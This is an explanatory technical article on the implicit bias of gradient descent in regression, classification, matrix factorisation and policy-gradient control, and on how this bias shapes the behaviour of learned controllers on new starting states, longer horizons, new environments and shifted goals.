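# Implicit bias of gradient descent and how learned controllers and policies behave on inputs absent from training

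## What does training leave undecided about a controller?

A controller is a rule that turns what a system observes into the action it takes next. A thermostat contains one, and so does a drone that steers around trees. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from the consequences of their actions, call it a policy. Many controllers are now neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts their parameters until they do well on a set of practice runs, which cover only some of the situations they will later meet. How a controller behaves in the other situations depends partly on a property of the training algorithm called implicit bias.

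The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a drone's position and speed. At each time step the controller observes all or part of the state and outputs an action. The dynamics give the next state, $x_{h+1} = f(x_h, u_h)$, where $x_h$ is the state at step $h$ and $u_h$ is the action. A cost function $c(x_h, u_h)$ assigns a number to each step, and the designer wants the total, $\sum_{h=0}^{H} c(x_h, u_h)$, to be small. The horizon $H$ is the length of run over which training adds up the cost. In reinforcement learning the designer usually maximises a reward instead, which is the same problem with the sign flipped. Some reinforcement learning problems have no fixed horizon, and a discount factor then shrinks the weight of later rewards, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains.

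Training runs the controller from a set of starting states and averages the total costs, which gives a function $J(\theta)$ of the controller's parameters $\theta$. Gradient descent computes the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, takes a small step the other way, and repeats: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla J(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When $J$ is the cost of a controller, this procedure is called policy gradient. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

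### A controller with a free axis

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies a family of problems in which it is easy to see what training leaves undecided. In the smallest case, the state $x$ is a point on a plane, the action $u$ is a push, and the next state is $x + u$. The cost of each step is the squared distance from the origin. The linear controller computes the push as $u = Kx$, where $K$ is a two-by-two matrix. Suppose training uses a single starting state, $(1, 0)$.

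The best the controller can do is to push the point straight to the origin, and every table of this form does so:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & a \\ 0 & b \end{pmatrix}$$

The training cost is then 1 for any $a$ and $b$. It comes entirely from the starting position, so no controller can avoid it. But $a$ and $b$ determine what happens from $(0, 1)$, where the next state is $(a, 1+b)$. With $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, the point goes to the origin in one step. With both at zero, the controller never pushes, and the point stays at $(0, 1)$ while the cost grows by one at every step. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the distance from the origin doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps.

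An objective is underdetermined when several solutions minimise it equally well. A linear control problem has a single best controller if the designer penalises large actions and trains from starting states that span the state space. Razin and colleagues review earlier theory that mostly made these two assumptions, and they drop both. They care about the underdetermined case because real training often uses few starting states, and a deployed robot will probably meet others.

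Neural networks are a second source of this freedom. The table $K$ has four entries, whereas a network often has more parameters than there are training examples. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning that it can fit its training data in many ways. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image classifiers on a standard dataset with random labels, and the classifiers fitted those labels perfectly or nearly so. One network with about 1.6 million parameters scored 86% on new images after training on the true labels, and 10%, the level of chance, after training on random ones. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can reproduce any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. So adding starting states on the second axis would determine a linear controller but not necessarily a neural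 one, which could give the right push at every training state and a wrong one in between.

Part of this freedom is harmless, since two settings of the weights that compute the same function behave identically everywhere. But the surplus parameters still change the course of training. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, analysed this for a one-dimensional system and a small neural controller. A gradient step on the network's weights changes its gains, the multipliers it applies to the state, by a rescaled gradient step with some corrections. In their problem, training still converges to the optimal gains with high probability, under conditions on the step size and initialisation. In problems with many optimal controllers, these changes to the course of training could well affect which one it reaches.

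Training also leaves behavior undecided in the kinds of model that are deployed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained production-grade models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The copies did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but diverged on stress tests, which is evidence that the data did not determine how the models would behave there. If the data themselves had been misleading, one would expect every copy to share the same fault. An example of misleading data is the skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions, because the ink did predict the label.

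### Implicit, explicit and inductive bias

Many controllers may minimise the training objective, but a training run ends at only one of them. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these minimisers rather than others. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, use the term for the particular global minimum that the algorithm attains in the limit. In the example above, the implicit bias determines $a$ and $b$.

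In explicit regularisation, the designer adds a term to the objective so that some of the tied solutions score better than others. A standard example is weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the parameters. A small penalty of this kind on $K$ would set $a$ and $b$ to zero, since any other value would increase the penalty without improving performance on the training run. This removes the ambiguity, but the result is the controller that never pushes from $(0, 1)$, so the behaviour is still bad.

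Researchers often try to describe implicit bias as a hidden penalty. Vardi states the aim as finding a function $R$ such that gradient flow ends at a parameter setting with the smallest $R$ among all those with zero loss. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more empirical approach. It assumes that a network's final weights minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty. The gradients of the loss and the penalty must then cancel, so the remaining loss gradient gives an estimate of the penalty. The method recovered the squared-weight penalty that theory predicts when training stops early. But it needs either a nonzero loss gradient at the end of training or updates that differ from the gradient. Plain gradient descent run to an exact minimum provides neither, because its implicit bias then lies entirely in which minimum it has reached.

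According to *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025), adding an explicit penalty can change the form of the implicit bias, so a designer cannot assume that the algorithm's other tendencies will stay the same.

Inductive bias, the wider term, covers everything that leads a learner to make one prediction rather than another on inputs absent from training, including the architecture, the choice of training data, any explicit penalty and the algorithm. Choosing a linear controller is already a strong inductive bias. A linear rule scales its output with the state, so training from $(1, 0)$ also fixes the push at $(5, 0)$ and at $(-3, 0)$. A neural network fitted to the same starting state could produce a different push from the linear controller's at both.

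Researchers disagree about why neural networks generalise well. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) argued from experiments that something other than network size limits what networks learn, and suggested an implicit control on the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues then found that explicit regularisation mattered less than most people had assumed. Removing both weight decay and random cropping of the images lowered one network's test accuracy only from 89% to 86%. That result suggested that gradient descent might be responsible. According to a rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, weight settings that generalise well occupy most of the volume of settings that fit the data, so almost any reasonable search would find one.

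One way to compare the two is to replace gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random sets of weights until one fits the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* for matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the learner builds an unknown matrix as a product of others. They scored the result only on directions orthogonal to the training measurements, much like the second axis above. Guess and check fell to the level of chance as the network grew wider. It improved until it was perfect as the network grew deeper, though they showed this under narrower assumptions. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. Even in this simple model, then, whether gradient descent is needed depends on the network, and the results shouldn't be used to estimate how much it contributes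 in a real controller.

### Four kinds of unseen input

A drone trained in a thousand randomly generated forests needs only in-distribution generalisation to fly through another forest from the same generator. Out-of-distribution generalisation, or extrapolation, is good performance on inputs from a different distribution. For controllers, the term covers at least four distinct situations.

The simplest kind of input absent from training is a new starting state. The system, the cost and the horizon stay the same, but the run starts from a state where no training run started, as on the second axis. Training runs may still have passed through similar states, which matters for linear controllers.

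On longer runs, the controller must keep working past its training horizon. A robot that moves one metre down a corridor per step, and that trained on ten-step runs, never reached the twentieth metre in training. Controllers also operate in closed loop, meaning their actions change their next inputs, so a small error at one step can alter every later step. Kirk and colleagues discuss a related ability called productivity, a term from research on language for extending predictions beyond the length seen in training.

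A new environment can change the system itself, for example with a more slippery floor, a different camera angle or a maze with other walls. Kirk and colleagues describe a common test, the Procgen suite of video games, in which a policy trains on 200 generated levels and then faces the full range. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split the interaction between a policy and its surroundings into components that can shift separately, including the starting states, observations, dynamics and reward. In the benchmarks and experiments they examined, the ranking of methods varied with the component that shifted, and no method was best under every shift. A claim that a policy is "robust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its testers changed.

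Goals that produce the same behaviour in training can also produce different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a cleaning robot might train in rooms where the dirt always lies beneath the window. A policy that heads for dirt and a policy that heads for windows earn the same reward there. If the dirt is by the door instead, the second policy drives skilfully to the window and misses the dirt. The reward rule is the same as in training; only the correlation between dirt and windows has changed. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

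### Why classical bounds do not settle these cases

The generalisation bounds of classical learning theory guarantee that, with enough examples, a model's error on the training sample will be close to its average error on fresh data from the same distribution. These bounds are weaker for large networks, even on data from that distribution. One standard ingredient of the bounds, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this quantity is near its maximum for networks that fit random labels perfectly, which makes the bound trivial.

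A change of distribution is a separate difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists it among the questions that theories of approximation, optimisation and generalisation cannot answer by themselves. The best-known attempt to extend the bounds is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier $h$, their first theorem bounds the error $\varepsilon_T$ on new inputs by the error $\varepsilon_S$ on the training distribution plus two further terms:

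$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the correct labels in the two settings, and $d_1$ is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If the distributions have no inputs in common, $d_1$ equals 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound then holds for every classifier and is useless.

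Ben-David and colleagues also give a finer version, which counts only differences that matter to the models under consideration. It measures how much more often two models in the class can disagree on the new inputs than on the training inputs. Suppose the models are classifiers that divide the plane by a straight line through the origin, the training inputs lie on the horizontal axis, and the new inputs lie on the vertical axis. Two classifiers can then agree on every training point and disagree everywhere on the vertical axis except at the origin. The added term is 1 and the bound is useless again, even if some classifier in the class is right on both axes. The two classifiers correspond to different values of $a$ and $b$ in the controller example. More generally, *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) observes that bounds of this type assume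 some overlap between training and test inputs.

Guarantees for controllers exist when new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) treats each environment as one data point and adapts a family of bounds from supervised learning. Using 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, it obtained a guarantee that a small drone would cross new courses without collision 88.6% of the time on average, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. An extension allows some difference between the training and test distributions, but the horizon and cost function must be fixed beforehand. The guarantee covers new starting states if the training distribution included them, but it does not cover runs longer than that horizon.

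More training data would not help either when two goals agree on the training distribution but differ elsewhere. The dirt-seeking and window-seeking policies have the same expected reward on that distribution, so no held-out sample from it can separate them. A bound that holds for every model in a class must also cover the models that fit the data but do badly elsewhere. There is no limit to how badly a model can do on the second axis, because raising $b$ above zero drives the point away from the origin, faster for larger $b$, while the training cost stays at 1. Any sharper prediction must use information about which fitting solution gradient descent reaches.

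## Which solution does gradient descent choose in supervised learning?

In supervised learning, the training data pair each input with a correct output, and the model's predictions have no effect on which inputs come next. This makes implicit bias easier to work out than in control. For linear regression, a short calculation fully identifies the solution that gradient descent reaches.

### Linear regression

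A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and training minimises the squared error. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_n 2\,(w \cdot x_n - y_n)\, x_n$$

Each term is a number multiplied by a training input, so every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. The weights can therefore move only in directions that lie in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such combinations.

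Suppose we train a linear model on one example, $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 2$. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it. Gradient descent from zero can only move along $(1, 1)$, so the two weights stay equal, and the only equal weights that fit are $(1, 1)$. This is also the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. Its norm is $\sqrt{2}$, whereas $(2, 0)$ has norm 2. On the new input $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the training input, the trained model predicts 0. The weights $(2, 0)$ would predict 2 there, and $(0, 2)$ would predict $-2$.

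The prediction of 0 comes from the starting point. If the weights start at $(1, -1)$ instead, they move along $(1, 1)$ and stop at $(2, 0)$. The model then predicts 2 on the input $(1, -1)$, just as it did before training. Gradient descent never changes a linear model's predictions on inputs perpendicular to all the training data, so starting from zero amounts to assuming that the right answer on those inputs is zero.

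In general, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution that fits the training data and is closest to where it started. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) that this holds for any step size that lets training converge, and also when each step uses only a random subset of the data. It also holds with momentum, where each step repeats part of the previous one, if training starts from zero.

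Changing the algorithm changes the solution. Mirror descent is a family of methods that measure distance between weight settings differently from gradient descent. One of these methods multiplies each weight by a factor, whereas gradient descent adds to it. Suppose the training example is $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 1$, and both methods start from weights $(1, 1)$. Gradient descent ends at $(0.6, 0.2)$ and the multiplicative method at $(0.5, 0.25)$. Both fit the example exactly, but on the input $(1, -1)$ gradient descent predicts 0.4 and the multiplicative method predicts 0.25. Gunasekar and colleagues also found that for some methods, such as natural gradient descent, changing only the step size changes the final solution.

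If a teacher supplied the correct push at $(1, 0)$ and the controller in the earlier example were trained by ordinary regression, its free entries $a$ and $b$ would likewise keep their starting values. In policy gradient, the controller's own pushes determine which states enter the gradient, so the result is harder to predict and norm minimisation can fail to describe it.

Adding a layer complicates this result even if the model stays linear. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that multiply the input by one weight matrix and then by another. As before, the part of the first matrix that lies outside the span of the data never changes. But the second matrix does change, and it multiplies that part, so predictions on inputs perpendicular to the data can drift during training even though no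 training example constrains them. Min and colleagues found starting conditions that prevent this drift and make training end exactly at the least-norm solution. Wide networks with suitably scaled random initial weights nearly meet these conditions, so they end close to that solution.

A small norm is useful because some generalisation bounds depend on the norm of the weights rather than their number. Vardi connects this to double descent, in which test error rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its data, then falls again as the model grows further. The usual explanation is that a larger model gives gradient descent more solutions that fit the data, including simpler ones. But these bounds, like the earlier ones, apply only to new data from the training distribution.

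### Classification and the maximum margin

A linear classifier assigns an input to the positive or negative class according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that some $w$ classifies every example correctly. For an example with label $y$, which is 1 or $-1$, the usual losses, such as the logistic loss, shrink roughly like $e^{-y\,(w \cdot x)}$ as $y\,(w \cdot x)$ grows. The classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of $w$, so doubling the weights of a correct classifier lowers the loss without changing any decision. No finite weights therefore minimise the loss, and under gradient descent the weights grow without bound.

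Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. They showed that the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that satisfies $y_n\,(w \cdot x_n) \ge 1$ for every example, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$.

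This happens because the examples nearest the decision boundary come to dominate the gradient. Suppose the training data are two positive examples, $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 0)$. At zero weights both have equal influence, so the first step goes along their sum, $(5, 1)$. As the weights grow, the loss on $(4, 0)$ shrinks much faster than the loss on $(1, 1)$, because $(4, 0)$ is further from the boundary. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from $(1, 1)$, and the weights turn towards $(1, 1)$, which is the maximum-margin direction. The classifiers after one step and at the end of training are both right on all the training data, but the first puts the new point $(1, -2)$ in the positive class and the second puts it in the negative class.

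Unlike in regression, the starting point makes no difference in the end. The weights keep any component they started with outside the span of the data, but it becomes a vanishing fraction of the weight vector, which grows without limit. The step size doesn't matter either, as long as it is small enough for training to converge.

However, convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues suggest that the slow convergence explains why accuracy on new data can keep improving long after the classifier has fitted every training example, even while the loss on held-out data rises. The rising loss need not mean the classifier is getting worse, since growing weights increase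 the penalty on each remaining mistake. Such long training may not be necessary in practice. Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent achieves a good margin on most of the data much sooner.

The theorem also depends on the exponential shape of the loss. Vardi notes that losses with a heavier tail lead to a different bias. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, also changes the bias.

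### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The closest analogous result for neural networks applies to homogeneous ones, where multiplying all the parameters $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have this property if no unit adds a constant. In that case $L$ is the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight.

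Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the normalised margin, which removes the effect of this scaling:

$$\bar{\gamma}(\theta) = \min_n \frac{y_n\, \Phi(\theta; x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

Here $\Phi(\theta; x_n)$ is the network's output on example $n$. They proved that once the network classifies all its training data correctly with a low enough loss, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases, and that the smoothed and exact versions converge to each other. When they trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, the margin kept rising after the networks fitted the data. It rose slowly at a constant step size and much faster when they increased the step size as the loss fell.

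This is weaker than the linear result. Lyu and Li proved that the limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every maximum-margin solution must satisfy but other points can too. It is like knowing that a curve is flat at some point without knowing whether that point is a peak. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that the limit always maximises the margin in fully connected linear networks but may not even be a local maximum in two-layer ReLU networks. They constructed a dataset on which random initialisation leads to such a failure with positive probability. In one example, the weights of one unit grow forever while another unit stays as it was at the start, so the network ends up relying on only the first.

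Modern networks usually have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to many such networks. The result requires that the departure from exact scaling grow more slowly than the output, and that training first reach a sufficiently low loss. The weights then converge in direction to a KKT point, the same weaker conclusion as in the homogeneous case. For other algorithms, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) likewise states its results as KKT conditions, for a margin defined relative to a choice of norm.

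Even a true maximum would be a maximum over parameters, and its meaning for the learned function depends on the architecture. In a "diagonal" network, each input coordinate passes through its own chain of two weights, $u$ and $v$, so its effective weight is $w = uv$. For a given $w$, $u^2 + v^2$ is smallest when $u$ and $v$ are equal in size, and it then equals $2|w|$. Keeping the squared parameters small therefore keeps the sum of the absolute effective weights, their $\ell_1$ norm, small. Minimising this norm tends to set many weights to exactly zero. A fully connected linear network can represent the same functions, but gradient descent on it favours a small Euclidean norm.

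### Matrix factorisation and low rank

For some models, no norm seems to describe the bias. In matrix factorisation, the learner sees some entries of an unknown matrix, or some weighted sums of them, and must work out the rest. It writes the matrix as a product $W = W_2 W_1$ and runs gradient descent on both factors, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. The task can't be solved without some assumption about the unknown matrix, usually that it has low rank. In a rank-one matrix, for example, all rows are multiples of a single row. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space along different perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

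Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank solutions even though nothing in the objective asks for them. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain the mechanism with a simple case in which the learner sees the whole matrix, the matrix is symmetric, and every singular value $\sigma_i$ of the learned matrix starts at the same small number $\alpha$. If the target for $\sigma_i$ is $\mu_i$, then gradient flow gives

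$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = 2\sigma_i\,(\mu_i - \sigma_i)$$

While $\sigma_i$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate $2\mu_i$, and it reaches its target after a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$. Singular values with larger targets therefore reach them first, and a smaller $\alpha$ increases the time between arrivals. For example, if the targets are 4 and 1 and $\alpha$ is one millionth, the second singular value is only 0.00014 when the first reaches 99% of its target. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the second is already 0.84 at that point.

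When every entry is observed, the smaller singular values eventually reach their targets. But when some entries are missing, a low-rank matrix may fit all the observed ones before the smaller singular values have grown, and then training stops. Li and colleagues argue that gradient flow from infinitesimally small starting weights matches an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. This algorithm first finds the best rank-one solution it can. If that does not minimise the loss, it adds a tiny component in the direction that reduces the loss fastest and trains again with rank two, and so on. They prove the match under some technical assumptions and support it with experiments. They also show that in deeper factorisations the effect appears at larger, more realistic starting weights.

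An earlier view was that the bias minimises a norm. Suriya Gunasekar and co-authors conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from a small start finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The two views often agree, since a small nuclear norm usually goes with a low rank. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case where they conflict. The learner sees three entries of a two-by-two matrix and must fill in the fourth:

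$$W = \begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0, and the value that minimizes any other norm also lies within some bounded range. Every completion has rank two, but the matrix gets closer to rank one as the missing entry grows.

Gradient flow makes the missing entry grow without limit about half the time. Razin and Cohen show that if the factors start out balanced in size, the determinant of $W$ keeps its initial sign throughout training. With common random initialisations, this sign is positive with probability one half. The determinant is the product of the entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. If it is positive, the main-diagonal product must stay above the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1 during training. The bottom-right entry shrinks to 0, so the missing entry has to grow. When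 the bottom-right entry is 0.01, the missing one must be about 100 or more. As the training loss goes to zero, the missing entry and every norm of the matrix go to infinity, while the matrix approaches rank one.

This is strong evidence against norms as a general explanation, since a single dataset rules out all of them. It doesn't strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, because the conjecture assumed that training converges to a finite matrix, but a counterexample from Li and colleagues does. The divergence is fairly sensitive to the data. If the visible 0 is replaced by a small nonzero number, Razin and Cohen's lower bound on the norms becomes finite, though it can still be far above the minimum.

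It is less clear how far the tendency toward low rank extends to ordinary networks. Razin and Cohen saw a similar tendency in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network, and low-rank learning also appears in recurrent models. But Vardi reports work that found no such tendency in the weight matrices of two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on small datasets. For a single ReLU unit trained from zero with squared error, no norm or other useful function of the weights exactly describes which solution gradient flow finds. The Euclidean norm still works as an approximation, since the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

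### Starting weights and step size

Gradient descent can reach different solutions from two initialisations that compute the same function. Vardi describes a diagonal network whose effective weight on each coordinate is $u_+^2 - u_-^2$. If all the $u_+$ and $u_-$ start at the same value $\alpha$, the effective weights start at zero whatever $\alpha$ is. But as $\alpha$ approaches zero, training finds the solution that fits the data with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, and as $\alpha$ becomes very large, it finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. With the training example $x = (1, 2)$, $y = 1$, a tiny $\alpha$ leads to weights near $(0, 0.5)$ and a huge one to weights near $(0.2, 0.4)$. On the input $(1, 0)$, the two models predict roughly 0 and 0.2 respectively.

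The reason is similar to the one in matrix factorisation. When the weights start very small, they grow in proportion to their own size, so those that reduce the loss fastest become much larger than the rest. If the weights start large, they all need only a small relative change to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a linear model. Researchers call this the kernel regime.

In classification, the effect of initialisation should eventually disappear, but this can take a very long time. Vardi cites an analysis of diagonal networks trained until the loss reaches a fixed small value, such as $10^{-10}$. If the starting weights are large relative to that target, the network still shows the Euclidean bias when training stops, although the theorem for infinite training predicts a sparse solution.

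Step size affects which solution gradient descent chooses because gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that is too sharply curved. Near a one-dimensional minimum with loss $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, $\theta$ converges to the minimum, and if it is above, $\theta$ overshoots by more each time. In linear regression, every solution that fits the data has the same curvature, so the step size made no difference there.

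In a network, solutions that fit the data equally well can have different curvature. For example, the smallest possible two-layer network has output $uvx$, and training it on $x = 1$, $y = 1$ with squared error gives the loss $\frac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$. Any $u$ and $v$ whose product is 1 fit the data, and the largest curvature there is $u^2 + v^2$. This is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$. With a step size of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is at most 20, so it can settle at the first point but not at the second. Both points give the same function, so in this example the step size affects the weights but not the network's behaviour.

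The step size does change the learned function in other cases. Vardi describes a result for diagonal networks on certain data, where large steps lead to the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm and small steps to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. In ReLU networks with a single input, large steps favour smoother functions. The limit of $2/\eta$ also seems to matter in ordinary training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that the curvature often rises to this limit and then hovers around it, while the loss fluctuates but falls overall. Researchers call this the edge of stability, and standard convergence theory doesn't cover it.

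### Would random weights do as well?

These results describe which solutions gradient descent reaches, but leave open whether gradient descent causes good generalisation. The volume hypothesis attributes good generalisation to the abundance of good solutions instead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states the hypothesis as the claim that gradient descent reaches solutions with a given test loss about as often as randomly chosen parameters would. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes volume as the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces.

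Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether guess and check generalises as well as gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did about as well, but Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 and found it clearly worse. They attributed the earlier result to how the 2022 study initialised its networks and normalised the loss. In their experiments, widening a network helped gradient descent but not guess and check. Both studies could use only small training sets, because the number of guesses needed rises steeply with each added example.

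The proofs by Alexander and colleagues show why width hurts guess and check in matrix factorisation while depth helps it. Their width theorem covers activation functions that are symmetric about the origin, such as the identity and tanh. As the layers of a random network become wider, the entries of the matrix it produces become more like independent random numbers, so fitting the training measurements gives less and less information about the perpendicular test directions. The chance that a fitting draw generalises therefore approaches the chance for a draw made without the data. For normally distributed weights, the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Gradient descent provably recovers the matrix in some of the same settings, so it is necessary for generalisation there.

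Depth helps because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues assume that the true matrix also has rank one, that the activation is linear, that the measurements are informative enough to determine low-rank matrices, and that each draw is rescaled to a fixed size. Under these assumptions, the probability that a draw that fits the data generalises badly falls as one over the depth. This result supports the volume hypothesis, but mainly for targets that match the architecture. If the true matrix had high rank, there would be no reason to expect random draws of a deep network to recover it.

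The experiments used five-by-five matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, and the results matched the theory. The main theorem fixes how closely a draw must fit the data and then increases the width, so it does not rule out that guess and check would work with a stricter requirement. The theorems exclude this only under stronger assumptions.

The most recent test suggests that the amount of data explains much of the earlier disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or $-1$. Guessing weights until a network fit the training data would have taken far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. These estimates gave them the test accuracy of a typical network that fits all its training data.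 The table compares this accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent, for the simplest of the three architectures they studied, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Dataset | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
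| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds solutions far better than the typical one. With 600, its advantage is less than half as large. Pakman and colleagues saw this decline in most of their comparisons, though for the deeper network on MNIST the gap widened again between 300 and 600 images. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, where the advantage is greatest. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and found that typical solutions in many models generalised at least as well as those from carefully tuned training. That is consistent with the advantage shrinking as data increases, but gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points at 600 images in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. Networks with two-valued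 weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to represent simple functions, is a more basic explanation than volume. Volume alone can't make a solution generalise well, because generalisation depends on the test data. Many different weight settings compute the same simple function, while a complicated function may correspond to very few. If a random draw of the weights computes the target function with probability $p$, guess and check needs about $1/p$ draws on average, and the number of training examples it needs grows only with $\log(1/p)$. Guess and check therefore generalises well from little data if the target is simple for that architecture, and badly if it isn't.

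## What does that choice imply for inputs far from the training data?

Researchers have worked out what the bias towards simple functions implies for some kinds of unfamiliar input. Most results concern supervised learning, so they apply most directly to a controller trained to copy a teacher's actions and are only suggestive for one trained by policy gradient.

### Straight lines beyond the data

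A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions and applies one linear rule, plus a constant, in each. The number of regions is finite, so a straight path away from the origin eventually enters a last region and stays there, where the output changes at a constant rate. This is true for any weights, but the weights determine where the last region begins and what the slope is there.

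Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, used the implicit bias of gradient descent to say more. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the kernel regime, which here means infinite width and infinitely small steps. For any direction $v$ and any $h > 0$, they proved that the slope approaches a constant $\beta_v$ as the distance $t$ grows:

$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| = O(1/t)$$

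The predictions of ordinary networks of various depths and widths became nearly linear almost as soon as inputs left the training range. A straight line fitted to them outside that range always had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

Suppose a drone must push against air drag equal to the square of its speed, and a network learns the required push from flights at speeds up to 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts a push of $9 + 7 \times 6 = 51$ at speed 10, about half of the required 100. Xu and colleagues' networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

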